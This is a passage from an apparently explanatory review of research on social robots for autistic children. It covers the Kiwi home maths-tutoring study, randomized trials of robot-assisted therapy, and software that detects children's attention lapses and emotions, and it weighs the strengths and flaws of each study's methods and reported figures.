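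Caregivers also reported that the children made more eye contact and tried more often to communicate, both with them and with other people. But the caregivers had taken part in the sessions and knew what the researchers hoped to see. Scassellati and colleagues call the study an open-label pilot, meaning everyone involved knew the children were receiving the treatment. They also acknowledge that they could not separate the robot's effect from that of the rest of the system. Half an hour a day of cooperative games with a parent might help a child even without a robot.

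### Trials with a comparison group

Randomized trials of robots for children with autism are clearly possible, even though the children vary so much. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, December 2025) reports two. Both tested therapy meant to improve joint attention, imitation and turn-taking.

The first trial had 69 children, with an average age of 4.4, and offered 12 biweekly sessions in a clinic. Robot-assisted therapy produced outcomes equivalent to conventional treatment, and the children who had it were significantly more engaged. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) explains that the measures of engagement were smiling and eye contact. The second trial had 63 children, with an average age of 5.9, and used a simpler set-up suitable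 for schools or homes. After five sessions, outcomes were again equivalent to standard treatment. The Star adds that children in this trial imitated a robot better than they imitated a person, which is encouraging only if the skill carries over to people.

Neither trial included a group without therapy, so equal improvement in both groups could mean that the robot helped as much as a therapist would or that the children were improving anyway. The review *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* (2026) ranks the trials among the more rigorous in the field but notes that they showed the robot to be equivalent to standard care, not superior.

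A robot that only matched a therapist's results would still be very useful to a family that cannot get a therapist, if it could work without one. But according to Scimex's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, a therapist supervised the robot-assisted sessions. Kiwi worked without a therapist and spent most of its time on maths. The trials therefore cannot confirm the children's maths gains with Kiwi or substitute for its missing social results.

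The earlier trials also do not settle whether robots improve social skills. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) combines five randomized trials of humanoid robots, involving 151 children with autism. The average effect on social communication was 0.45, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.42, a range that includes moderate harm as well as a very large benefit. The 0.45 is not comparable to the 0.53 for Kiwi's numerical operations result, because the first is a difference between groups and the second is a change within a single group.

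There is also some evidence that a robot can hold a child's attention at the expense of other people. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 40 children with autism, aged 5 to 9, who had already used a commercial robot called Qrobot. They randomly assigned families to keep the robot for the next eight weeks or give it up. Children who kept it became less anxious, but those who gave it up improved more in social motivation, understanding emotions and showing empathy towards caregivers and other children.

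Meng and colleagues are cautious about the cause because they did not record how the children spent their time, and parents may have played with them more once the robot had gone. Their finding is almost the opposite of Ragusa's account, in which attachment to Kiwi brought children closer to their families. Both could be right. A parent or sibling was often in the room during Kiwi's sessions, and a robot that a family uses together may affect a child differently from one the child plays with alone.

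## Whether the children stayed engaged, and whether a robot could tell

Kiwi could only teach maths to a child who was paying attention. The Interaction Lab interviewed families during their month with Kiwi and later studied video of the children playing. The interviews suggest most children stayed fond of the robot. The video is less encouraging, and two of the lab's papers differ on whether the children's attention faded.

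### What the families said

Pakkar and colleagues interviewed eight children and their families weekly in six homes. Seven of the children got on well with Kiwi, and most described it as a friend. One boy told it, "We make a great team," and wanted to name a family pet after it. Another said Kiwi didn't make him feel bad when he got a problem wrong.

Children's first reactions to Kiwi didn't reliably predict how they would feel later. One girl's family had to persuade her to play, but after two weeks she asked for Kiwi as soon as she woke up. The boy who wanted to name a pet after Kiwi was at first afraid of how it looked. In the second week his family worried that he was avoiding subtraction, but by the last week he was counting on his fingers and starting hard problems himself.

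The eighth child, a boy, was used to technology and had other apps, but Kiwi's movement and speech scared him, and he never got over his fear. When his family covered the robot with a towel for a couple of weeks, he became more comfortable with the rest of the system, and the games worked better for him. He reacted badly again when the towel came off, and his parents asked the lab to take Kiwi away early.

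Two families noticed social changes. The girl who had needed persuading began talking to other pupils about Kiwi, whereas before she had mainly talked to adults. A parent of the boy who had avoided subtraction said he had no friends at school until Kiwi got him talking more to other children. The lab did not test these parents' impressions.

Pakkar and colleagues also report average ratings of 6.1 for how much families liked Kiwi, 5.7 for usefulness and 6.1 for closeness to the child, on what they describe as a five-point scale. These averages are too high for a five-point scale. The ratings were probably out of seven, because Clabaugh and colleagues describe a seven-point scale for the interviews in the same project.

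One robot broke down twice in the home of two siblings, which Pakkar and colleagues think lowered that family's ratings. In another home, a software error kept Kiwi's eyes open for long periods, and the children sprayed the robot with a water gun without breaking it. Kiwi's faceplate came off when the girl who had grown so fond of it hugged it.

The lab planned for Kiwi's departure by having the robot say from the first day that it was trying to get home, so the children knew it would leave. Three of them were still worried as the end approached. Another girl, who called Kiwi a friend, was tiring of it by then and said she wouldn't be sad to see it go.

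An unplanned parting can be much harder. In 2024 Embodied, a company Matarić had co-founded but had not been involved with since 2016, announced that it was closing. Its children's robot, Moxie, would stop working because it depended on servers the company could no longer pay for. Longreads (2026), introducing a report by Sara Harrison for MIT Technology Review, quotes a parent who described their autistic child as "devastated". Kiwi could not have failed this way because it ran without an internet connection.

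### How much of the time the children were engaged

Only seven of the 17 children had enough usable video and audio for the lab to study their attention. Jain and colleagues analysed about 21 hours of these recordings, roughly two to four hours per child, using only the part of each session between the first and last games. One researcher labelled every moment as engaged or disengaged. A child counted as engaged when paying full attention to the activity, responding immediately to the robot or seeking guidance from someone else in the room. Two other people independently labelled a fifth of each child's video, and agreement was high (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

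The children were engaged 65% of the time on average. The least engaged child managed 48% and the most engaged 84%.

That average probably overstates Kiwi's success somewhat. It covers only time in sessions, so a child who refused to play did not lower it. The seven children did not include the two who played the fewest games, and probably did not include the frightened boy, who seems to be the child Clabaugh and colleagues call P1.

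Children were engaged about 70% of the time if the robot, Kiwi, had spoken in the past minute, and less than half the time otherwise. Jain and colleagues conclude that well-timed speech can bring a child's attention back. This may be true, but Kiwi spoke mostly in response to what the child did, such as making a mistake or finishing a game. A child who had wandered off gave it little to respond to, so the child's disengagement may sometimes have caused the silence.

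### Did attention fade over the month?

The two papers that report the 65% average reach opposite conclusions about what happened over time:

| | Clabaugh and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children analysed | 7 | 7 |
| Average engagement | 65% | 65% |
| How they divided the month | By session | By tenths of each child's data |
| Change over the month | No trend (*p* = 0.99) | Decline in every child (*p* < 0.01) |
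| Typical engaged period | 13 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Typical disengaged period | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |

The steepest fall that Jain and colleagues describe is from 82% in the first tenth of one child's data to 19% in the last.

These are almost certainly the same seven children. The youngest and oldest in the later paper were 3 years 11 months and 7 years 2 months, the same ages as P16 and P17 in the earlier one. But Jain and colleagues count three girls among the seven, while Clabaugh and colleagues count only two among all 17, so at least one of the papers contains a mistake.

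Neither paper explains the disagreement, but they divided the month differently, which could account for it. For example, if one child's engagement falls steadily from 90% to 70% over 20 sessions and another's falls steadily from 60% to 40% over ten, their average starts at 75% and drops to about 60% by the tenth session. Then the second child has no more sessions, and the average jumps to 80% before ending at 70%. Each child's engagement fell by 20 percentage points, but the group average ends only five points below where it started. Dividing each child's data into tenths avoids this problem because every child contributes to every point.

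Other differences may have mattered. An analysis by session gives a five-minute session the same weight as an hour-long one, and Jain and colleagues left out the tutorial and any activity before and after the games. The papers don't show how much each of these contributed.

The decline is the more believable result, since it comes from following each child from beginning to end. It conflicts with Pakkar and colleagues' view that the children's interest outlasted the robot's novelty, although a child can like a robot without concentrating on its games. The girl who was tired of Kiwi still said she liked it. The children had also been playing the same few kinds of maths game for weeks, so they may have been bored with the games more than with the robot.

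### Easier games, less attention

Clabaugh and colleagues found that children whose games settled at a higher level of challenge were more engaged. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Differences between children accounted for 91% of the variation in engagement, much more than differences between levels.

They blame the software for adapting slowly, which gave children who needed easy games too many hard ones first. If that were the main reason, engagement should have recovered once the games became easier, unless the early discouragement lasted. But Jain and colleagues found that engagement fell in every child.

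One simpler explanation is that younger children tend to know less maths and to concentrate for less time. P16, the youngest of the seven, had the lowest level of challenge and the second-lowest engagement. Another is that a distracted child makes more mistakes, which would lead the software to choose easier games. Seven children are too few to separate these possibilities.

### Teaching software to notice a lapse

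During the home study, Kiwi did not use any measure of attention to choose what to do. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether a future version could, so they trained software on the labelled recordings.

For each second of play, the software received data from video, audio and game records. The video data covered the child's gaze, head position and facial expression, and the number of people in view. The audio data covered qualities such as pitch and loudness. The game records included the level of challenge, the number of wrong answers, and the time since the robot had last spoken. Video was the most useful source, but using all three worked best.

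The most successful method was gradient boosted decision trees. A decision tree classifies a moment through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the child is looking at the screen. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Jain and colleagues got nearly the same results from only seven measurements, including gaze, distance from the camera and time since the session began. Using so few measurements makes the software easier for a therapist or parent to understand.

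They trained it in two ways that would be practical in a real home. One kind of model learned from data on other children and then made predictions about a child who wasn't in that data. The other learned from the first part of a child's own recordings and made predictions about the rest.

Both kinds of model reached an AUROC of about 90%, meaning that they would score a randomly chosen engaged moment higher than a randomly chosen disengaged one about nine times in ten. Guessing would score 50%. For models that learned from other children, training on six children was only 3% better than training on one. A model trained on the first tenth of a child's own data reached only 77%, but one trained on the first half reached 87%.

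The paper's abstract reports "approximately 90% accuracy (AUROC)", which the university's publicity shortened to "90% accuracy". Most readers would take that to mean that the software labelled 90% of moments correctly, but AUROC is a different measure. A program that labelled every moment as engaged would be right 65% of the time without detecting any lapses.

For a robot that is supposed to win back a child's attention, recall for disengagement matters more than AUROC. Models trained on other children detected 61% of disengaged moments. Models trained on the child's own early data detected only 45%, probably because children were more engaged early in the month, so the software had fewer lapses to learn from. AUROC can be high even when recall is low because it measures only whether the scores are in the right order, while recall depends on the score below which the software calls a child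 disengaged.

Jain and colleagues also trained models on random samples from the whole month, and these detected 82%. But a robot in a home could not learn this way, because it would need labelled video of sessions that had not happened yet. The test was also easier, because a child looks much the same from one second to the next and the models had often been trained on the moments just before and after the ones they were tested on.

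### When should the robot step in?

The software did not need to catch every glance away from the screen, because most lapses were short and children usually came back from the short ones by themselves. Lapses of about ten seconds or more made up 75% of all disengaged time. During these longer lapses, a child might play with toys, turn to a sibling or leave altogether, and a caregiver usually had to bring the child back.

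Jain and colleagues therefore proposed a simple rule. The software estimates the probability that the child is engaged and averages it over three seconds. If the average is below 0.35, the robot says or does something to regain the child's attention. For example, if the estimates for three successive seconds are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the robot waits. If the next estimate is also 0.1, the average falls to about 0.13 and the robot acts.

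On the recordings, this rule would have caught 73% of the long lapses, typically 2.5 seconds after they began. It would also have interrupted 15% of the periods when the child was engaged.

Interrupting 15% of engaged periods would mean that the robot disturbed a child who was concentrating almost as often as it caught a long lapse. Engaged and disengaged periods alternate, so 100 lapses come with about 100 engaged periods. Jain and colleagues defined long lapses so that only a quarter of all lapses count. The robot would catch about 18 of those 25 and interrupt about 15 engaged periods. A lower threshold or a longer average would reduce the interruptions, but the robot would then miss more lapses. A small movement by the robot may be harmless, while a question could make a child lose count.

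No child ever played with a robot that followed this rule. The recordings can show when the robot would have acted, but not whether the child would have started paying attention again. Using the rule on a live robot would also change the data the software relies on. One of its most useful inputs is the time since the robot last spoke, which resets with every attempt to regain the child's attention. The software might then classify a child as engaged partly because the robot had just spoken, even if the child had ignored it.

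### What went wrong with the recordings

Many of the difficulties came from ordinary family life. The camera sat on top of the tablet, where children and caregivers kept moving it. Some caregivers pointed it at the floor or at the robot during breaks instead of switching the system off. Every family put Kiwi in the living room, so the microphone picked up televisions, pets, kitchen appliances and lawn mowers. Siblings, friends and neighbours interrupted, and the camera sometimes missed people who were in the room.

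The software that located the child's face gave low-confidence results in 38% of video frames, though usually for only about three frames in a row. Behaviour also varied between children and from one session to the next, most of all when the children were disengaged. A sample of seven children was too small to include all the ways a child might stop paying attention to a maths game.

Jain and colleagues suggested that the software could flag the moments when its predictions were least certain, for a caregiver or therapist to label after the session. This would let the software adapt to a new child with little extra work, but the team had not tried it in homes.

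### From attention to emotion

How a robot should respond to a child who has stopped paying attention depends on the reason. A frustrated child may need an easier game, and a bored one may need a harder game or a rest. *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions* (Shi, Groechel and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from four children in the same home project to estimate valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how active or alert the child is. People labelled each as high or low over 19 sessions, about eight hours of recordings, and agreed with one another slightly more than 80% of the time.

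A general model reached an AUROC of 90% for arousal and 83% for valence. The researchers then trained a model for each child on the other children's data and a small amount of that child's own, which they weighted more heavily. These models improved on the general model by 2% for arousal and 3% for valence, and on models trained only on the child's own data by 5% and 4%. Each model was tested on sessions that came after its training sessions, because a robot would also have to use past sessions to interpret new ones. The gains were statistically significant but small, and they come from four children. The models improved mainly at recognizing low arousal and unpleasant feelings, the states a robot most needs to detect.

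This work also used earlier recordings, although Jain and colleagues had called live use in real homes the most important next step. *Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors Aimed at Fostering Social Grit* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2021) set out a plan for robots that would respond to emotion and help autistic children with social anxiety, a more directly social aim than Kiwi's maths games. It is unclear whether the lab has since let a robot act on its own estimates of an autistic child's attention or emotion.

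### Home robots in 2026

Long home studies remain difficult. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), a paper on robots that guide people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, still lists fading novelty, recovering from faults and working with little supervision among the main challenges. Families using Kiwi had already faced all three problems by 2019.

Even in their randomized home trial, Meng and colleagues did not log how much the children used the robot, so they could not tell whether use declined over the eight weeks. The children who stopped using the robot made more social progress, so the researchers recommend that designers plan for it to shift the child's interaction to other people and eventually leave. Kiwi already had a story about going home, which provided for its departure.

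What a robot should count as a lapse in engagement may depend on its purpose. The lab counted a child as engaged when he or she asked a sibling for help with a game, but not when the child turned away to play with the sibling. That is reasonable for teaching maths, but a robot meant to help a child get along with other people should probably not interrupt that play.
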